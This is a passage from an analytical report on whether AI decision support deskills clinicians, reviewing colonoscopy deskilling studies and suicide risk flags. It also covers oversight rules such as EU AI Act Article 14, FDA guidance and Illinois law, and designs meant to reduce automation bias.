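During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was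 introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Van Zyl mistakenly calls this a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The relative decline was about a fifth, and a detection rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. The rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

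Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 per colonoscopy, then 0.063). They found six cancers before the change and eight after. These numbers are small, but they suggest that any extra growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the four centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may simply have been more rushed or tired.

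The mix of patients may have changed too. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they couldn't fully check whether patients from the waiting lists were at lower risk.

In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the detection rate on days with the software on should have been about 34%. It was only 25.3%, below the earlier unaided rate. Something seems to have lowered detection on days both with and without the software. Busier clinics, different patients or doctors becoming less careful every day could have caused this. The software may also do little in ordinary practice. Several observational studies have found no benefit, although Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports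 a clear one from over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that trials comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work by the same doctors will overstate the AI's benefit if exposure to AI lowers unaided performance. Someone who saw only the second period would think the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the same doctors had done better without it a few months earlier.

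The rate also fell more at the two centres that started highest (by 8 and 12 percentage points) than at the other two (by about 1 and 4). Chance could explain part of this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good autumn will tend to do worse afterwards. That tendency doesn't explain the overall fall, because nobody had picked the four centres for their good autumn.

Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as generating a hypothesis rather than settling one, which seems about right. They were replying to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Sánchez likewise classes the result as a "signal", the label for findings that rest on a single study or a weak design.

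### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which doctors returned to working without the AI software in the third phase. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the trial measured the share in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

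| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of experience by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

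The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before the researchers tested them, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the AI.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years with the software installed in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other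 reasons.

Taken together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors look unlikely. A smaller or temporary drop remains quite possible.

### Lost skill, missing skill and less effort

People use "deskilling" to mean at least three things. One is that a clinician loses a skill she once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

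A trainee who relies on AI may never learn the skill. Lenharo also describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, which is the skill someone supervising an AI most needs.

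Alternatively, a clinician may still have the skill but put less effort into using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when polyp-detection software was running.

Less effort seems the most likely of the three explanations in Poland, if the AI was responsible at all. Osmani doubts that doctors who averaged over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed instead. Van de Sande and colleagues add that a change of habits isn't always bad. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining.

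To tell these apart, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for perhaps a year. Everyone would take an unaided test at the start and the end, on cases with known answers. Near the end, the researchers would also watch unaided routine work, when nobody was making a special effort. The AI group's results, compared with those of the other group, would point to the cause:

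| | Routine work without AI | Test with every reason to try hard | After a few weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse | Worse | Recovers with practice |
| Less effort | Worse | No different | Recovers once habits change |
| Skill never learned (trainees) | Worse | Worse, with no earlier peak | Still needs teaching |

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. Such trials need fewer doctors, but doctors who lose a skill while using AI in the first half might still lack it in the second.

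Early evidence on trainees is mixed. The engineers learned less with AI, but *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with polyp software later scored better on quality measures when working independently. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect differences between the doctors rather than their training. The type of help may also matter, because polyp software shows a beginner where to look, while a coding assistant can do the task for her.

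Lacking a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole surgery didn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they don't need to know how.

Suicide risk assessment is a long way from that point. The first model in the US veterans' programme did not flag 98% of the patients who died by suicide in the following month, so those patients relied entirely on unaided human judgement. Models may also depend on clinicians' skill. If clinicians became worse at interviewing, models that use answers from their interviews, like those at Mass General Brigham, would become less accurate.

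### Which parts of risk assessment might fade

Any comparison between colonoscopy and suicide risk assessment has to consider each part of the clinician's job separately. A polyp is there whether or not the doctor sees it, and a pathologist can examine it afterwards. A clinician learns of a suicidal thought only if the patient decides to mention it, which depends on how the clinician asks and whether the patient trusts her. Clinicians who use risk flags still have to hold that conversation themselves.

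Noticing cues is the part of assessing risk most like finding polyps. Staff who rely on software such as Cerebral's to flag messages may read the unflagged ones less closely. A model that reads only diagnoses and prescriptions can't detect cues in the room, such as a long pause or a change in how someone dresses, so a clinician who uses one has less reason to stop looking for them. Van Zyl worries instead that a psychologist who divides her attention between the client and prompts on a screen will miss emotional signals. That would be distraction rather than a loss of skill, and it should stop when she turns the screen off.

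Asking about suicide unprompted is more of a habit, and habits can fade quickly. There may be a hint of this in the Vanderbilt trial, where neurologists who got only an icon documented fewer assessments than in the year before the flags. If that drop was real, it resembles the Polish doctors' results on days without AI.

Flags could also improve clinicians' skill. Polyp-detection software takes over some of the looking, but a flag prompts a neurologist to have more conversations about suicide than she otherwise would. If she used to ask twice a year and now asks every week, she will probably become less awkward at it, though she may not ask when no flag appears.

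A risk score most directly replaces the clinician's overall judgement of risk. If a psychiatrist sees the score first, she may stop weighing the evidence for herself. She may not lose much accuracy as a result, since emergency clinicians' ratings at Mass General Brigham were only slightly better than chance, and therapists working alone foresaw almost none of their clients' deteriorations. But without practice, she might lose the ability to explain why a particular patient worries her, which she needs to dispute a score or plan the patient's care.

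### What is known about mental health clinicians

Direct evidence would come from measuring how well psychologists, psychiatrists or crisis counsellors assess risk without AI, before and after a period of working with it. The published evaluations of the Vanderbilt, Cerebral and veterans' systems did not measure this. The main evidence of lost diagnostic skill in Van Zyl's commentary is the Polish study. The commentary also cites a study of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. However, the participants came from the general population, and people who dislike thinking hard may be more inclined to use AI in the first place.

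Clinicians' opinions are much better documented. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of what mental health clinicians think about AI and found over-reliance among their concerns. Lenharo mentions an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. Worry is a poor measure of skill, though, and the people who worry may be the ones who take care to keep practising.

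Records of real patients would not settle the question easily. Suppose the veterans' service collected about 270,000 risk ratings, as many as Saulnier and colleagues analysed, after clinicians had worked with a new kind of flag. By a standard approximation, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline in their predictive ability only if the AUC fell from about 0.60 to about 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. It would probably miss a loss of half that ability.

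Testing clinicians on invented patients is more practical. Experts can agree on each patient's risk beforehand, as they did for the written cases of veterans, and a few dozen clinicians can then rate the same patients before and after a year of working with AI flags. Written cases would test clinicians' overall judgement and, to some extent, whether they notice cues. To test whether clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts without being prompted, and how well they ask, researchers would need actors who mention such thoughts only if asked with some care.

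The same approach could be used to teach. Software that simulates a patient, or comments on a recorded session, could give a trainee crisis counsellor prompt feedback on whether she missed anything, which she rarely gets on the job. Four of the studies Hudson and colleagues reviewed covered tools that supervise clinicians or give them feedback on their performance. The review collected opinions of such tools, so it can't show whether people who use them get better at assessing risk.

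Practising on simulated patients carries a particular danger, because the developer decides what makes the simulated patient open up, and trainees will learn whatever works on the software. If it always discloses after two sympathetic remarks, a trainee may learn to rely on those remarks without learning how to help real patients open up. A fair test would compare trainees who practised with the software to trainees who spent the same time practising with a human supervisor, by having both groups interview actors without the software.

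## Rules and designs meant to keep the clinician's judgement independent

A clinician with good judgement may still not use it when there is a flag on the screen. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules meant to keep her in charge, and researchers have proposed designs that might help her resist wrong flags.

### What three sets of rules require

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of this bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias.

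The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most suicide risk models would probably count as medical devices and get the later date, but emergency patient triage is on the list of sensitive uses, which has the earlier date.

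Medical software may still be exempted from these rules. The consultancy Donawa reports that the 2026 amendment kept medical technologies under them, but Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center describes a separate proposal, from December 2025, that would take medical devices out of the high-risk requirements and let the Commission add specific ones later. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that proposal on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of it. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

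The law is unsettled on whether a supplier must show that clinicians actually resist wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will just put a warning about automation bias in the instructions, which they argue wouldn't be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a violation would be hard to prove. One bad decision rarely demonstrates a bias, and a court would need to know what the right decision was, which even the patient's outcome may not show in the case of a suicide risk flag. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that someone was approving outputs without reading them.

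Hospitals, not suppliers, control much of what causes automation bias, such as workload. The EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, but it mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties. Technical standards could spell out what each must do, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable.

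Article 14 has one much stricter safeguard, which covers software that identifies people from their faces or other biological features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule applies to a risk flag, even one that could lead to an involuntary admission.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision support for health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, advises suppliers to explain the software's logic, data and testing in plain language.

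The 2022 version of this guidance treated a risk score for a specific condition as a regulated device. The revision is more permissive in several respects, and it is less clear how it classifies a 30-day suicide risk score. Either way, the requirement concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and a supplier doesn't have to measure whether clinicians review anything. It is also hard to say what a neurologist would review when a score is based on many pooled decision trees. She could read a list of the facts that contributed to the score, but such lists did not protect prescribers from wrong advice about antidepressants.

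Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The law sets no standard for how careful the review must be, so a therapist who approved every draft within seconds might still comply.

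The Illinois law also forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A literal reading could prohibit software that searches a therapy client's messages for suicidal thoughts, even if the therapist checked its flags carefully. A model that used only diagnoses and prescriptions would be easier to defend under this rule.

### Whether to require AI in emergency departments

In May 2026, trainee psychiatrists at an American debating competition debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. The rule was hypothetical, but Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) sets out serious arguments on both sides.

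Supporters point out that emergency clinicians' own ratings are hardly better than chance. A model would review the whole record, which clinicians are already supposed to do but often don't. They also argue that a hospital can audit and correct a model's errors more easily than individual clinicians' inconsistent judgements, and that a requirement would force hospitals to improve outdated record systems.

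Opponents reply that most flags would be false. If 1% of patients were true cases, even a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct in only 8.3% of its flags. A false flag in an emergency department can lead to an involuntary hold, and a clinician who dismisses a warning takes on legal responsibility for that decision. Opponents want randomised trials to show fewer suicide attempts or deaths before anyone requires the models.

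Both sides overstate the evidence. The rise in AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 at Mass General Brigham describes the model's own predictions, which no clinician used, but supporters cite it as the effect of adding a model to clinicians' judgement. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, physicians changed their decisions in 59 of the 211 cases (28%) where the AI disagreed with them. Opponents put the share at nearly two-thirds, but that figure covers only the 30 physicians who had opposed treatment.

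Opponents also claim that clinicians who must use algorithmic scores report alarm fatigue within 30 days. They cite a study by Ancker and colleagues, which analysed logs of ordinary reminders and found little sign that clinicians became desensitised over time. They also say that AI hallucinates up to 94% of the time, but that figure comes from a test of how well AI search engines cite news articles and does not apply to a formula that calculates a risk score from a health record.

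The request for a trial first still seems right. One is already under way with emergency patients, and an accrediting body would lose little by waiting for the results. Requiring hospitals to calculate a score would also do much less harm if they could use the score only to prompt an assessment, not to decide whom to detain or send home.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal researcher Ben Green thinks that rules like Article 14 are based on the mistaken belief that people can oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do this, because they follow wrong advice, override correct advice and struggle to tell the two apart.

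He thinks the rules can therefore do harm. A government's promise that a person will check every output makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". The opponents of mandatory AI in emergency departments share the worry about who carries the legal risk.

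Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. The US veterans' programme uses the kind of government algorithm he has in mind, and he would not accept its 98% completion rate as evidence that oversight works.

One reasonable defence of oversight rules is that clinicians sometimes know decisive facts that a model lacks, such as the mix-up over heart tablets, and can use them only if they have a right to override it. The rules also give patients a responsible person to question. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may reflect a deliberate choice to accept some human error so that decisions stay with people. One drawback is that suppliers could protect themselves by encouraging clinicians to distrust correct advice, and the resulting errors would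 harm patients too.

If Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 correctly, Green's position is fairly close to that of oversight's defenders, since both would require someone to test whether oversight works. But if a test showed that clinicians couldn't oversee the algorithm effectively, Green would question whether to use it, while a defender of oversight might try a better design first.

### Deciding before seeing the flag

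The most popular design makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should stop them from anchoring on its answer or skipping the thinking altogether.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs for presenting AI advice with 199 people recruited online, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing advice and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

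In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a later and less encouraging study, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first seems to have made them less inclined to agree with the AI, without making them better at telling when it was right.

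That would help clinicians who follow flags too readily, but it could hurt those who already ignore good advice. The antidepressant prescribers lost far more by not following correct recommendations than by accepting wrong ones, and people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were reluctant to change their answers. Clinicians also don't always stick to a judgement they have committed to. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, some physicians switched to treatment.

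Patients seem to trust doctors more when AI highlights features of an image than when it suggests a diagnosis. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. In the second experiment, with 570 people, there was a similar gap when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor examined the images first. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice didn't clearly differ. Patients might react differently if the consultation were about suicide risk instead of eyesight.

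The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer spent no more time on the task than those who saw it immediately. But they had to read every X-ray anyway, whereas a neurologist would have to add a judgement about suicide risk to every appointment. If she were asked for one only when a patient had been flagged, she would know about the flag before making her judgement.

A clinic could partly disguise the flag by asking for ratings of some unflagged patients too. The table applies this to the invented health system from the start of the report, assuming each rating takes 15 seconds.

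| Patients the clinician rates first | Ratings a year | Time | Share who will attempt suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 417 hours | 0.5% |
| Flagged patients only | 5,375 | 22 hours | 7.4% |
| Flagged patients and as many unflagged ones | 10,750 | 45 hours | 3.8% |

The third option takes about a ninth as much work as rating everyone. Clinicians could still infer something from a request to rate a patient, but much less than from a flag. The health system would also get a record of clinicians' first judgements, which it needs to measure reliance. That record may be more useful than any direct effect on the decisions.

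No published trial seems to have tested having clinicians make their own judgement before they see a suicide risk flag. The method would fit easily into psychiatric services such as Mass General Brigham, where clinicians already record a risk rating. The software could withhold its estimate until they had entered theirs.

A weaker design shows the AI's output first and asks the clinician to confirm it. In *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) describe Psypilot, a platform that gives psychologists its suggestions as drafts for review. They recommend that clinicians actively confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences, and acknowledge that the platform needs independent evaluation in routine practice. Clinicians could easily start confirming suggestions without reviewing them. In Cenacchi and colleagues' simulation, adding a confirmation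 step made the programmed psychologists accept more of the AI's suggestions.

### Showing how unsure the model is

A clinician cannot tell a strong prediction from a marginal one if the flag reads only "elevated suicide risk". If the software also showed the probability, or warned that the patient's record contained too little information for a good estimate, she could decide how much weight to give each flag.

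In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model. When they could see the model's confidence, they relied on its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions were no more accurate. One likely reason is that the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for the participants, so their own judgement was no better than the model's.

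The same could happen with a patient who has no psychiatric history and denies suicidal thoughts. If the model were uncertain, the decision would go back to a clinician who had no better evidence. The display also depends on the model's calibration, which was imperfect at Vanderbilt.

Uncertainty in a risk estimate matters only if it could change what the clinician does. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 3%, with a plausible range from 1% to 9%. If a minute spent asking about suicide is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, she should ask, because the whole range is above that threshold. If an intervention such as an admission makes sense only above 5%, she needs to find out more first, because the risk could be above or below that threshold.

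A clinician can read a risk range in a few seconds. Some mental health systems already show graded information, such as the yellow and red warnings based on the Outcome Questionnaire, and clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' focus groups saw a prototype with a risk score. No published experiment has used either display to test whether showing uncertainty helps clinicians tell right flags from wrong ones.

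### Training on a model's typical errors

General warnings that AI makes mistakes don't help a clinician decide which flags to doubt. She might do better if she knew, for example, that a model counts accidental overdoses as self-harm or that a message filter misses certain slang.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of where an AI tended to succeed or fail at tasks such as spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. Across three tasks and 225 participants, they found that the descriptions could improve accuracy, both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong. Unlike making a judgement before seeing the AI's output, reading these descriptions can help people tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

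People may also need to see an automated aid fail before they check it more carefully. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only read that it might fail, though still not thoroughly enough.

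Clinicians can read a list of typical errors in a few minutes, and practising on a dozen invented patients might take an hour. Finding the errors takes more work, because somebody has to collect wrong flags and look for patterns, then do it again whenever the model changes, as the veterans' programme's model did in 2025.

Mental health services don't seem to have tested this kind of training. In a simple test, researchers could give half a group of crisis counsellors a list of their software's typical mistakes, then show the whole group the same mix of right and wrong flags.

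### Sending fewer alerts

Fewer flags would leave clinicians more time for each one. A service can raise the threshold for a flag, stop repeating flags for patients someone has just assessed, or interrupt clinicians only for the highest scores.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) studied the last option in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*. Two hospitals used the same software to detect dangerous drug combinations, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there complied with 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They complied with all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but only because the software wouldn't let them proceed otherwise. Clinicians weren't randomly assigned to the two displays, so other differences between the hospitals may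 explain part of the gap. The study also didn't show whether the additional alerts clinicians followed were ones they should have followed.

Raising the threshold saves clinicians time but misses more true cases. In the invented health system, it cut the number of flags from 5,375 to 1,245, which saves about 344 hours a year if each flag takes five minutes. It also cut the number of true cases flagged from 400 to 250. If clinicians respond to every flag at the higher threshold, they reach all 250. The lower threshold would reach fewer people only if the extra flags led clinicians to respond to fewer than 62.5% of the 400 true cases.

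Vanderbilt's neurologists chose to screen after 42% of pop-ups, which is below the break-even point. The trial used only one threshold, so nobody knows whether they would have screened after a larger share of pop-ups if they had seen fewer. The veterans' programme flags only the top 0.1% of patients and gets a response to nearly all of its flags, but it also requires clinicians to respond. No mental health service appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to different thresholds.

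Pausing repeat flags is probably the safer way to reduce the number of flags, because the clinician has already assessed the patient. But the pause must be short enough that the clinician doesn't miss a change in the patient. The psychiatrist who had closed the same patient's flag at six visits needed to notice that something had changed at the seventh.

### Checking unflagged patients at random

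None of these remedies helps a patient whom the model misses. A service could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of unflagged patients, preferably mixed with flagged ones and without showing who was flagged. This would regularly remind clinicians that an unflagged patient may still be at risk, and let the service estimate how many at-risk patients the model misses.

The time needed to check a random sample of unflagged patients depends on how thorough the check is. For a sample of 1,000, asking each patient a few questions for a minute would take 17 hours, while giving each a half-hour assessment would take 500. In the invented health system, 100 of the 94,625 unflagged patients will attempt suicide in the coming year, so the sample would include only about one of them. The service would therefore have to judge the model mainly by how many sampled patients disclosed suicidal thoughts,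 which misses those who deny them.

Messages take much less time to check. If one in 1,000 of Cerebral's unflagged messages showed a crisis that nobody had noticed, a specialist who read 3,000 at random each month would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. At ten seconds a message, this would take a little over eight hours a month. The specialist would find the model's misses faster by reading only messages that had passed the filter, but would then never discover phrases that the filter lacked.

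The service could also place some of the random messages in the specialists' queue as though the software had flagged them. If specialists marked many obviously harmless ones as crises, that would be direct evidence of over-reliance. The service would have to tell specialists beforehand that the queue contained test messages, and send any real crisis it found for an immediate response.

Mixing in too many harmless cases could make clinicians less alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. At Cerebral, about two-thirds of flagged messages counted as crises, so adding an equal number of random messages would still leave crises at about a third of the queue. True cases are already rare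 among patients flagged for suicide risk, and adding unflagged patients makes them rarer.

There seems to be no experiment on whether random checks improve clinicians' reliance on flags. The nearest example in mental health is the audit of the chatbot Ash. It took little human effort, but a language model chose which conversations the clinicians read, so they did not read a random sample. Where nurses already screen every patient, as in parts of Vanderbilt's hospital, a service can compare patients' answers with the risk model's scores without screening any extra patients.
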